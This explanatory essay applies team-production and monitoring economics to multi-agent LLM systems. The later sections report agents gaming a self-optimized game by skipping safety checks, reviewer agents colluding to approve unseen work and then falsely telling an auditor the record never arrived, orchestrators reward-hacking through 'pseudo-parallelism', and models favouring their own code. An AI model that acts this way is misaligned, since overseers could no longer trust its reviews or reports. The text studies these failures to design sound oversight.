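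Dropped constraints are only one way a divided task can fail. The widely used Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14. Its developers based it on more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems. To check that the definitions were clear, three people independently labelled 15 records. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The developers then used an LLM to label records in large numbers.

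| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task instructions; disobeying the role instructions; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting differently from one's own reasoning |
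| Checking the task | Stopping too early; not checking or checking incompletely; checking incorrectly |

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied the list to 310 attempts at finding the causes of computer outages. The three models tested were all from the second half of 2025, yet a failed attempt still had an average of 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history in 24 percent of its attempts, Kimi K2 in 7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two weaker models also acted differently from their own reasoning in more than 90 percent of the attempts examined, compared with 31 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

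A run can succeed despite some failure modes. Kimi K2 repeated steps in over 90 percent of its successful attempts, which makes sense because an engineer may need to check the same measurement several times. Stopping too early, losing the conversation history and failing to ask for clarification were much more closely associated with failure.

These attempts all came from a single agent using tools, but they contained failures that MAST classifies as misalignment between agents, such as an agent acting differently from its own reasoning. Finding such a failure in a multi-agent system therefore does not show that dividing the task caused it. To show that, researchers would have to give the same task to a single agent.

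MAST can also miss the problem that Shen and colleagues found. It counts an attempt as a failure if the system doesn't achieve its intended objective. If the recorded objective is to raise lending profits, an illegal plan that raises them counts as a success.

Sebin and colleagues report that rewriting prompts to address lost information improved performance by at most about 15.6 percent. Changing the system, for example by adding an agent that reminds the others of the current state or a program that decides when to stop, improved performance by up to 53 percent. The figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that some limits are better enforced by a program than by more instructions.

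### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a way for a program to enforce limits. Their motivating case is a system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. They define a contract with seven parts:

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

The contract consists of the input $I$, the required output $O$, the tools and skills $S$ that the agent may use, the resource limits $R$, the time limit $T$, the success criteria $\Phi$ and the conditions $\Psi$ that end the contract. A program outside the agent tracks what the agent uses and halts the agent when it exceeds a limit.

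An orchestrator can write contracts for its sub-agents, but their budgets $b_j$ can't add up to more than its own budget $B$:

$$\sum_j b_j \leq B$$

The shop's advertising allowances follow the same rule. Ye and Tan also let sub-agents that finish under budget return the remainder to a common pool. In the shop, the email agent could then spend any allowance the text-message agent didn't need.

Ye and Tan tested the contracts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. On 70 programming problems, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Contracts reduced average token use from 34,606 to 3,461, and much of the saving seems to have come from stopping a few runaway attempts. The agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The agents with contracts were also limited to three rounds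 instead of six, so a limit on rounds alone might have saved many of the same tokens.

In another test, three agents researched, analyzed and reported on 50 topics. The orchestrator never handed out more than its total budget because the program enforces that limit. One agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the program stopped it. The program receives the token count only after the model has finished responding, so it can prevent the next response but not shorten the current one. Ye and Tan also gave 24 crisis-communication tasks to single agents. Contracts reduced token use by 23 percent without a significant change in quality, and one agent without a contract never submitted an answer.

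None of these tests involved an ethical or legal rule. A contract could enforce the shop's advertising limit by counting messages, much as the research contracts limited web searches. But the owner would have to be careful about where to put such a rule. Ye and Tan consider a contract fulfilled when

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\phi_i] \geq \theta$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\phi_i]$ is 1 if criterion $i$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, and $\theta$ is the score needed for success. An agent can fulfil the contract while breaking the law if the weights add up to 1, the legal rule has a weight of 0.2, and the required score is 0.8. A legal limit should instead be a condition that halts the work as soon as an agent breaks it. The ban on pricing by ethnicity would have to be a condition of the orchestrator's own contract, because no sub-agent's contract covers both the postcodes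 and the prices.

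## Team production: whether agents shirk when effort is hidden

A token limit stops an agent from doing too much, but an agent that does too little is harder to notice, especially if several agents produce a single result together.

Alchian and Demsetz illustrated this problem of team production with two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh the load, but its weight doesn't show how much each man lifted. If the two split their pay equally, a man who lifts harder bears all the strain and receives only half of what his extra effort earns, so each has a reason to leave more of the weight to the other. When the online shop's three sub-agents each change a different file, the orchestrator can inspect the files one by one. But if two agents discuss how to round prices and submit one answer, the answer doesn't show whether both thought about it.

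### Why no division of the output works

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that a team can't restore full effort just by dividing its output differently. Suppose output $x$ depends on everyone's effort, and effort $e_i$ costs member $i$ an amount $c_i(e_i)$. The surplus is the output minus everyone's cost of effort. It is largest when each member's last unit of effort adds as much to output as it costs:

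$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i)$$

A member who receives $s_i(x)$ of the output instead works until the extra pay equals the extra cost:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i} = c_i'(e_i)$$

Both equations hold for every member only if each $s_i'(x) = 1$, meaning that each member receives the whole of any extra output. But the payments add up to the output, so the $s_i'(x)$ add up to 1, and they can't all equal 1 unless the team has only one member.

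Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this short proof covers only smooth sharing rules. A rule with a jump, such as a bonus for reaching a target, needs a more general argument. Suppose output falls slightly short of the efficient level. Nobody knows who held back, so the rule has to cut every member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by causing the shortfall. Near the efficient level, that saving is about equal to the lost output. A team of four would therefore have to cut total pay by about four times the lost output, but if it always shares out exactly what it produces, it can cut total pay only by the amount lost.

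Suppose a team has four members, its output equals their total effort, and effort $e$ costs a member $e^2/2$. The efficient effort is 1 per member. If the members split the output equally, each earns only 0.25 per unit of effort and so chooses an effort of 0.25.

| How the team divides its output | Effort | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient benchmark | 1 each | 4 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 0.25 each | 1 | 0.875 |
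| One member takes everything | 1 from that member, 0 from the others | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each member gets 1 if output reaches 4, and nothing otherwise | 1 each | 4 | 2 |

Equal shares are the best fixed split in this example, but they waste more than half of the possible surplus. Hiring more members doesn't help much, because ten members with equal shares would each choose an effort of 0.1 and still produce 1 in total.

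The target in the last row works because a member who slacks off loses 1 in pay to save at most 0.5 in effort costs. But if the team produces only 3.9, the members get nothing and someone outside the team has to keep the 3.9. Holmström therefore saw a role for an owner who does none of the work, and argued that this gives firms with such an owner an advantage over partnerships. The target also allows a second stable outcome in which nobody works, since one member alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn 1.

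Later economists found exceptions under other assumptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that members who dislike risk may work fully under a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that if the team can observe something about individual efforts, such as a rough ranking, an efficient rule can divide the whole output among the members.

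### Whether copies have anything to gain

Holmström's theorem assumes that members care about their own pay and effort. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had earlier defined a team as an organization whose members have only common interests, as quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006). If all four members in the example wanted to maximize total surplus, each would choose an effort of 1 no matter how they divided the output.

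Copies of a model that work for one owner seem to fit this older definition. A sub-agent doesn't get tired, and it can't keep the tokens it saves. The developer can also set rewards that an employer couldn't afford, because a reward in training is a number and doesn't have to come out of anyone's revenue. If the developer gives each of the four agents the team's whole output as its reward, each agent is rewarded with the full value of what its effort adds. The rewards then add up to four times the output, which is more than a firm could pay from its revenue.

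The objection fails if something gives each agent a private reason to limit its effort. To shorten answers, a developer might penalize each agent for the tokens it uses but divide the credit for the result equally. This would recreate Holmström's problem in the training reward. A prompt can create the same problem by telling an agent to finish its own assignment first and stay within its own budget.

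Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, model free riding in both human and AI teams, and treat computing as an AI agent's cost of effort. In their model, loyalty to the team counteracts free riding, and a developer can build in the equivalent by including teammates' results in an agent's reward. In the example above, an agent that values its colleagues' pay half as much as its own would choose an effort of 0.625 instead of 0.25. Yu and Pant tested their model with simulations and the history of the Apache web server project, where 15 people wrote over 80 percent of the code changes. They didn't run LLM agents, so their results don't show whether such agents free-ride.

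### A game about checking for someone else

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this directly with a text game. Each of two agents must choose one option from its own list. Every option has a visible value, but one is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. In the first stage, an agent can either answer an easy question of its own and earn 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee $k$ to check its partner's list. An agent that has checked can post an anonymous warning. Both agents then choose, and the right choice is the most valuable safe option.

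An agent earns 0.15 if its own final choice is right and another 0.50 if both agents' choices are right. If the fee is 0.10 and an agent chooses correctly only when its partner has checked for it, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner checks | Partner keeps the local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks | 0.55 for each | −0.10 for the agent, 0.50 for the partner |
| Agent keeps the local reward | 0.50 for the agent, −0.10 for the partner | 0.35 for each |

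Both agents do best if both check, but an agent that checks alone gets its worst outcome. A self-interested agent should therefore check only if it is at least 90 percent sure that its partner will too.

To remove this uncertainty, Malenfant ran a version with a scripted partner. If the agent checked, the team always succeeded, and if it didn't, the team always failed. The total value of success was 1, and the experiment varied the share $\alpha$ that went to the agent. Keeping the local reward was worth $0.35 + 0.15$ to the agent, and checking was worth $0.15 + \alpha - k$. A self-interested agent should therefore check only if its share exceeds

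$$\alpha^*(k) = 0.35 + k$$

With a fee of 0.10, the boundary is a share of 0.45. Checking always benefited the team, because it produced 1 and cost the agent at most 0.75 in total, at the highest fee of 0.40. But an agent whose share was below the boundary lost by checking.

Five models each made 3,015 decisions, 45 for each of 67 combinations of fee and share. In 1,395 of these decisions, checking meant a private loss. The table shows how often each model checked, and then the team's success rate in the full game, where every agent ran on that model and none were scripted.

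| Model | Share 0.05 below the boundary | Share 0.05 above it | All decisions at a private loss | Team success in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 46.3% | 77.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 99.3% | 70.2% | 22.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 97.9% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost exactly as Holmström's theory predicts. Across nine fees, the share at which they began to check differed from the predicted share by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra. Opus 4.8 also switched close to the predicted share, with an average error of 0.030, but it often checked when its share was much lower. It therefore helped more readily when its private loss was large than when it was small. Fable 5 helped almost regardless of its own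 payoff.

Miscalculation does not explain why the five models helped at a loss to themselves, since each correctly answered at least 99.7 percent of separate questions about the payoffs. In one explanation, Fable 5 noted that keeping the local reward would give it 0.05 more, but declined to endanger its partner for "a tiny private gain". Such explanations may not reveal what caused a decision, but they show that the model had the right figures in its context.

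Malenfant's experiment supports the reply to the objection by showing that a private payoff written into a prompt can make a model stop helping its team. GPT-5.6 Sol may have refused to help at a loss to itself because it was obeying the prompt, which assigned the private objective, so the result isn't evidence that models are selfish by nature. An owner who wants agents to check each other's work should therefore be careful about giving each one its own target.

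### Checking in the full game

A model's willingness to help at a private loss didn't predict how well its team did. In the full game, Fable 5 checked in only 27 percent of cases, passed on usable information in 2 percent, and often broke the required format. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped at a private loss in the scripted version, but in the full game it always checked and always succeeded.

In theory, neither agent in the full game gains by abandoning a partner that checks if the fee is at most 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both are still better off if both check, but each would gain by stopping while the other continues. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked 70 percent of the time at a fee of 0.30, but only 4 percent at 0.40. It largely stopped only once checking no longer benefited the pair, although a self-interested agent would have stopped once the fee passed 0.15. Opus 4.8 reduced its checking more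 gradually, from 87 percent at a fee of 0.15 to 46 percent at 0.30.

Larger teams make checking riskier, because one agent that doesn't check ruins the result for everyone. In a team of ten, with a fee of 0.10, a self-interested agent should check only if each of the other nine is at least 98.8 percent likely to check. Opus 4.8's rate of checking fell from 90 percent in teams of two to 15 percent in teams of ten, and its teams of six or more never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol kept checking 96 percent of the time. Its teams of ten succeeded in 69 percent of games, close to the 66 percent expected if each agent were independently right 96 percent of the time. Its larger teams failed more often because small errors added up across agents, not because agents shirked.

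### A prompt that made checking unnecessary

Malenfant then let the models improve their own instructions. In a procedure called GEPA, a model reviews the records and scores of its past games, proposes new instructions, and keeps those that score better. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, but its rate of checking fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent.

The agents had found that the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, a pattern Malenfant had deliberately put into the game. In all three sets of instructions it produced, Muse Spark told agents to avoid the top option and take the next best. An agent that follows this rule can keep its local reward and still choose correctly, which earns 1.00 per game, compared with 0.55 when both agents check.

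Malenfant kept the instructions fixed and changed the pattern linking visible value to safety. When the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, team success fell to 12.5 percent, compared with 89.1 percent under Muse Spark's original instructions. When the least valuable option was always the unsafe one, success fell to zero, compared with 100 percent under the original instructions, because the agents kept rejecting the best option although it was now safe. Opus 4.8 also produced three sets of instructions that reached 100 percent before the changes. One required agents to check every time and still worked after both changes. The other two relied on the pattern and failed as Muse Spark's did.

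This wasn't shirking in Holmström's sense, because the agents that stopped checking left no work for anyone else. Skipping the checks was efficient as long as the pattern held. But no one can tell from the score alone whether a team is checking or has learned to guess. If every fault in the shop's test cases were in the newest file, a reviewer might learn to reject that file without reading it. It would get a perfect score until someone put a fault in an old file.

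Malenfant's remedy, called CREDIT, uses sets of practice games that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no guess can be right in all of them. It also replays each game with and without the check, and credits the check only if it beats the best alternative in every version. With instructions developed this way, Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 checked every time and succeeded in every game under all three patterns. OLMo-7B, a much smaller model, checked 99 percent of the time but succeeded in only 42 percent of the original games, because its agents often failed to pass on or use what they learned.

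These instructions also produce unnecessary checks. When the unsafe option is also the least valuable, a sensible agent wouldn't choose it anyway. Muse Spark still checked every time, although only 7 percent of its checks improved the score. A team has to accept these extra checks to get CREDIT's protection against a change in the pattern.

### Passive agents in jointly trained teams

Before LLMs, researchers who trained several agents together had already found that some became passive. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a "lazy agent" problem in reinforcement learning, training in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. Once one agent has learned to do something useful, a second agent that experiments may get in its way and lower their shared reward. The second agent therefore learns to do nothing, even though its reward doesn't penalize effort.

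Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a similar problem in a pair of LLM agents trained to solve mathematics problems. One agent planned and monitored the work, and the other carried out the steps. Both used the same weights and received the same reward, which depended only on the final answer. As training went on, the second agent increasingly left its messages blank or repeated the planner's words, and the planner did nearly all the reasoning.

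Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model from using a particular message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. During training, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the pair scored 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent after. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6 percent but didn't fully restore the second agent's influence.

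Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula. It divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation, $T$, so that long conversations don't dominate:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{T} Z_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the contribution of turn $t$ to the change in the model's weights, and $Z_t$ is the contribution before the division. Suppose two conversations reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, and $Z_t$ is the same size in both. Each turn of the short conversation then has three times as much effect on the weights as each turn of the long one. Conversations with a passive agent tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula reinforced passivity.

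This explanation works for successful conversations but not for failures. Zhang and colleagues write that training also penalizes a short failure less than a long one. But under their formula, the short failure's larger weight should discourage it more. Experiments still support changing the formula. Their improved system's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3 to 47.9 percent when they restored the original division.

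The improved system drops the division, rewards messages that influence later steps, and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Model size | Single agent, trained | Pair, untrained | Pair, ordinary training | Pair, improved training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
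| 14 billion parameters | 58.1% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The pair did worse than a single trained agent with ordinary training, but better with the improved training. Some of this gain came from the ability to start again, which might also help a single agent. But removing the reward for influence reduced performance more than removing that ability, which suggests that getting both agents to contribute mattered more.

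### Assigning credit to members

If all agents receive the same reward, an agent that did nothing gets as much credit for a success as one that solved the problem. Researchers call the task of working out who deserves what the credit assignment problem. One solution is to replay the work without a member and give that member the difference:

$$D_i = x(\text{everyone}) - x(\text{everyone except } i)$$

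The second term doesn't depend on what member $i$ does, so any extra output that $i$ causes raises $D_i$ by the same amount. Each member is then rewarded for all the output they add, which Holmström showed is impossible when the rewards must add up to the team's output. The rewards $D_i$ may not add up to the output, but training doesn't require them to. Malenfant's replays with and without a check apply the same idea.

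The Shapley value, from game theory, instead divides the whole output. It averages what a member adds over every order in which the members could have joined the team. Suppose agent A solves 50 problems alone, agent B solves 30, and together they solve 70. A adds 50 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 45. B adds 30 or 20, so its value is 25. The two values add up to 70, which makes this method better suited to dividing real money. But the number of orders grows quickly, from six for three agents to more than 3.6 million for ten.

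Zhang and colleagues avoid running every combination by using an approximation inspired by the Shapley value. They group messages that express similar ideas in different attempts and average their influence on the next step. A confident mistake can also influence the other agent, so the reward for a correct final answer has to offset influence that isn't useful.

A poorly designed reward for individual activity can encourage useless work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes "pseudo-parallelism", in which an orchestrator earns a bonus for parallel work by starting sub-agents that do nothing useful. The developers of Kimi, a Chinese model, added a separate reward for finishing subtasks to prevent this. Managers who are paid by the number of people they supervise have a similar incentive to hire people they don't need.

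### Shirking or redundancy

An agent that contributes little may be responding to a private cost, may have learned a passive habit in training, or may have nothing to add because the other agents already have the same ideas. The agents' output can look the same in all three cases, but only the first is moral hazard. The owner has to know the cause because the remedies differ.

An experimenter can detect strategic shirking by changing the private payoff described in the agent's prompt while keeping the task and the agent's abilities the same. A passive habit should persist after this change. GPT-5.6 Sol went from never checking to always checking when its share rose by 0.10, so its earlier inaction was a response to incentives. The two agents in Zhang and colleagues' study had no separate rewards, so they could not have been shirking strategically.

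Redundancy can be tested by removing the other agents. If the quiet agent then does the work well, it was able to do so all along and contributed little because another agent was already doing the work. Zhang and colleagues' measure of influence can't identify redundancy on its own, because a correct message that repeats what the planner already knows also has little influence.

Lack of skill can look like shirking too. In the full game, the small model Gemma-2-2B checked in 78 percent of cases but shared usable information in only 9 percent, and its teams never succeeded. Its agents paid the fee and got nothing for it, so a larger share of the reward would not have helped.

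Moral hazard doesn't appear to explain most of the disappointing teams in earlier experiments. The debating agents whose thirty answers were worth about as much as one had nothing to gain by withholding effort. In the Minecraft experiment by Kim and colleagues, the agent that checked an inventory everyone could already see did exactly what the orchestrator had assigned, so better incentives would not have made its report more useful.

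## Monitoring: who checks the work and when checking fails

An owner can tell a lazy agent from a redundant one only if someone examines the work closely. Alchian and Demsetz proposed that teams have a specialist monitor who watches the members, sets their pay and can replace them. But monitoring is also work, and it is hard to check how well the monitor does it, since a foreman who spends the morning in his office can still report that everyone worked hard.

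Their answer was to let the monitor keep the surplus, as the residual claimant. Any shirking she overlooks then costs her money, so in theory nobody has to monitor her.

### Who could keep the surplus in an AI organization

In the online shop, only the human owner is in that position. The owner keeps the profit from selling in a second currency and bears the loss if customers pay the wrong price. But the three sub-agents' work comes to 120,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words, which would take the owner about six hours to read even if it were as easy to read as a novel. In practice the owner will pass most of the checking to another agent, which has no money to gain or lose from the result.

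A developer can imitate giving the reviewer a stake in a project by training it on a reward that depends on the whole project's outcome. This works only as well as someone can measure that outcome. The training also teaches the reviewer habits from past projects, which doesn't give it anything to lose on the current one.

Even among people, a monitor who keeps the surplus doesn't always monitor well. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, considers a worker whose effort only the monitor can verify. If the worker's pay comes out of the monitor's surplus, she saves money by never confirming that he worked. Nothing stops her from doing this in a single transaction, though she may refrain if she expects to deal with him again.

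### Testing the monitor with planted faults

Rahman's alternative gives the monitor no share of the surplus. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none.

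Let $\mu$ be the probability that Ann leaves the till alone, and suppose counting costs Bob 1. Ann pays $1/\mu$ for a correct report that all is well and $1/(1-\mu)$ for a correct report of a mismatch. If Bob counts, he can expect

$$\mu\cdot\frac{1}{\mu} + (1-\mu)\cdot\frac{1}{1-\mu} - 1 = 1$$

If Bob doesn't count and gives the same report every night, he can also expect 1. Slightly higher payments therefore make counting the better choice. Rarer tests require a larger payment for passing one. If Ann takes money one night in ten, Bob has to earn 10 for correctly reporting a mismatch.

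Airport security services test inspectors by superimposing images of bombs on their screens. The owner of a software shop could similarly plant a fault in one code change out of ten and record whether the reviewing agent finds it. These tests are useful even if the agent earns no wage, because the owner can replace a reviewer that misses too many faults, and a developer can use the same tests as a training reward.

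The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what to expect, so in an AI organization the reviewer must not have access to files or messages that reveal which faults the owner planted. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, or the reviewer may learn to recognize the tests, much as the agents in Malenfant's game learned to avoid the top option without checking it.

### Rewarding only what the monitor can measure

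A diligent monitor can still do harm if she sees only part of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides effort among several tasks, $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$. The effort costs the agent $C(t)$ and brings the principal a benefit $B(t)$. In the simplest version, the principal sees the measurements $x = t + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error, and pays a wage of $\alpha^{T}x + \beta$. The agent chooses $t$ to maximize $\alpha^{T}t - C(t)$. Knowing this, the principal sets the rewards $\alpha$ to maximize

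$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,\alpha^{T}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

Here $r$ measures how much the agent dislikes risk, and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the measurement errors. The last term is the cost of making the agent's pay depend on luck.

Now suppose there are two tasks and nobody can measure the second. The best reward for the first is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

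The subscripts on $B$ and $C$ stand for rates of change, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the error in measuring the first task. If the measurement is exact or the agent doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1.

Suppose the shop scores its payment agent on how many tests its code passes, and nobody measures how easy the code is to maintain. An extra unit of effort on tests is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of effort on maintainability. If a unit of effort on maintainability is also worth 1, the best reward for the tests is 0.5. If it is worth 2, the best reward is zero, even though the program counts the passed tests without error.

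Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result for a building contractor whose unmeasured work, such as attention to detail, is essential. If the contractor can shift effort freely between tasks, any bonus for finishing on time draws all effort away from the details, so a fixed wage is best. The result assumes that the contractor does a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the customer asks. LLM agents generally fit that description better than people do. An owner can often tell an agent to balance speed and care, and adding a score for speed may spoil that balance.

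Another remedy is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. One agent could make the checkout page load faster, which a program can time, while another with no numerical target writes the explanations for customers. This is a reason to separate roles even among copies with identical skills. It works only if the tasks can be separated, and making a piece of code fast may not be separable from keeping it readable.

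### Supervisors who side with the workers

Before his work with Aghion on authority, Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied a firm with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many faults there are. If the two can't make private deals, the principal can simply pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor has no reason to lie, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the report. (Tirole assumes that the supervisor does inspect the parts, which is the step that Bob might skip.)

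Private deals between the worker and the supervisor change this. If a bad report would cost the worker $10, he will do the supervisor favors worth up to $10 in return for a good one, and the supervisor loses nothing by agreeing. In Tirole's example, the principal has no other sign of quality and the supervisor can always understate the faults, so the reports are worthless and the principal does best not to hire a supervisor. The problem disappears if the supervisor doesn't mind risk and bears the whole profit or loss, which makes him the residual claimant.

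The favors are seldom money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state organizations often covered for their workers in return for a quieter workshop. Such understandings take time to develop, so a firm can rotate supervisors, bring in outside auditors, or impose rules that leave the supervisor nothing to decide.

An LLM agent that reviews one change and then shuts down can't benefit from a returned favor, but agents that work together for longer might. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports exploratory tests in which agents running on GPT-6-Luna approved or rejected a partner's work. Agents that had colluded before accepted work without seeing its full record in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents. When the researchers closed the channel between the agents, the colluders accepted only 4 of 60. When an auditor asked, none of the colluders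 covered for its partner, and they said that the record had never arrived. The approvals fit Tirole's view of colleagues who go easy on each other, while the answers to the auditor suggest that an outside auditor can get the truth, at least from this model.

A reviewer can also be biased without making a deal with the worker it checks. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on code changes presented either as their own work or as someone else's. The models rated their "own" changes as more correct and less risky, and approved more of the insecure ones. The effect on approvals was strongest when the change appeared as the model's own turn earlier in the same conversation.

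*Style, Not Self* (2026), a controlled study of whether models recognize their own code, attributes models' guesses about who wrote a program to surface features of the program's style. It found one clear case of self-preference, in Claude Haiku, but that case did not hold up under the study's controls. Such results can easily mislead. In an early version of the experiment, the prompt happened to list the authors' names in the same order as the programs, and most models scored 86 to 99 percent from the order alone.

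The two studies are compatible, since a model may favor work it has been told is its own even if it can't recognize that work unaided. An owner can avoid this bias by starting a new instance for each review and not telling it who wrote the code. This costs far less than rotating supervisors, which gives firms the same protection.

### When a check costs more than it saves

Even an unbiased check may not be worth making. Let $q$ be the share of changes that contain a fault, $d$ the share of those faults that the checker finds, and $f$ the share of sound changes that it wrongly rejects. A check costs $k$, reworking a rejected change costs $r$, and a fault that reaches customers costs $L$. If rework always leaves a sound change, checking pays when

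$$q\,d\,(L - r) > k + (1-q)\,f\,r$$

Suppose the checker finds 60 percent of faults and wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound changes. A check costs $2, rework costs $10, and a missed fault costs $100. If 20 percent of changes are faulty, the average check prevents $10.80 of losses, net of rework on the faults it catches, and costs $2.80, including rework on sound changes. If only 2 percent are faulty, it prevents $1.08 and costs $2.98. The check breaks even at a fault rate of about 5.5 percent, so a better worker can make the checker unnecessary, unless a single fault is very expensive.

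False alarms shift this point considerably. If the checker rejects half of all sound changes, checking is worthwhile only when at least 12 percent of changes are faulty. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of prompt and found that they often judged that correct code failed its requirements. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because a benchmark can label faulty code as correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) therefore scored newer models' answers on the same pairs of programs twice, once against the published labels and once against audited ones. It also cites a finding by Tong and Zhang that an LLM judge was too strict partly because it demanded error handling that the task didn't need. An agent that has to satisfy such a reviewer will add unnecessary code.

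The effort a check takes also depends on the task, since some work is easier to check than to do. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge each other's answers. Checking helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. A completed Sudoku takes a moment to check, however long it took to solve. Checking helped less with factual questions, because a model that can't supply the correct answer can't recognize it either.

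Checking can also limit damage without improving the final result. Kim and colleagues' centralized organizations amplified errors far less than independent agents did, but solved no more tasks than a single agent.

### A checker that makes the same mistakes

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is about what a monitor can measure, and Tirole's is about whether she reports it. Both assume that the monitor and the worker are different people, with different training and blind spots. In an AI organization, they are often two copies of the same model.

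Suppose a worker and a checker each decide whether a change is safe to release, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. A mistake gets through only if both are wrong. If $q$ is now each one's error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, the chance of this is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the worker's mistakes that the check catches |
|---|---|---|
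| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 40% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The checker has the same accuracy and cost in every row, but at a correlation of 0.56 the owner pays more than twice as much per mistake caught as with an independent checker.

The two middle values are real measurements. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLMs judge which of two answers was better, using pairs with a known right choice. They used the same formula for effective team size as Bertalanič and Fortuna. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The table shows results for stronger models on 400 pairs.

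| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six of these | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The same six and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

A majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly more often than one of them alone. If the three had made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Although they come from different companies, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

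Adding weak judges more than doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.88 independent judges to 3.83, but the larger group was still less accurate than the three best judges alone. An owner should therefore not choose checkers only for being different, since random guesses are also independent of every model but don't help find errors.

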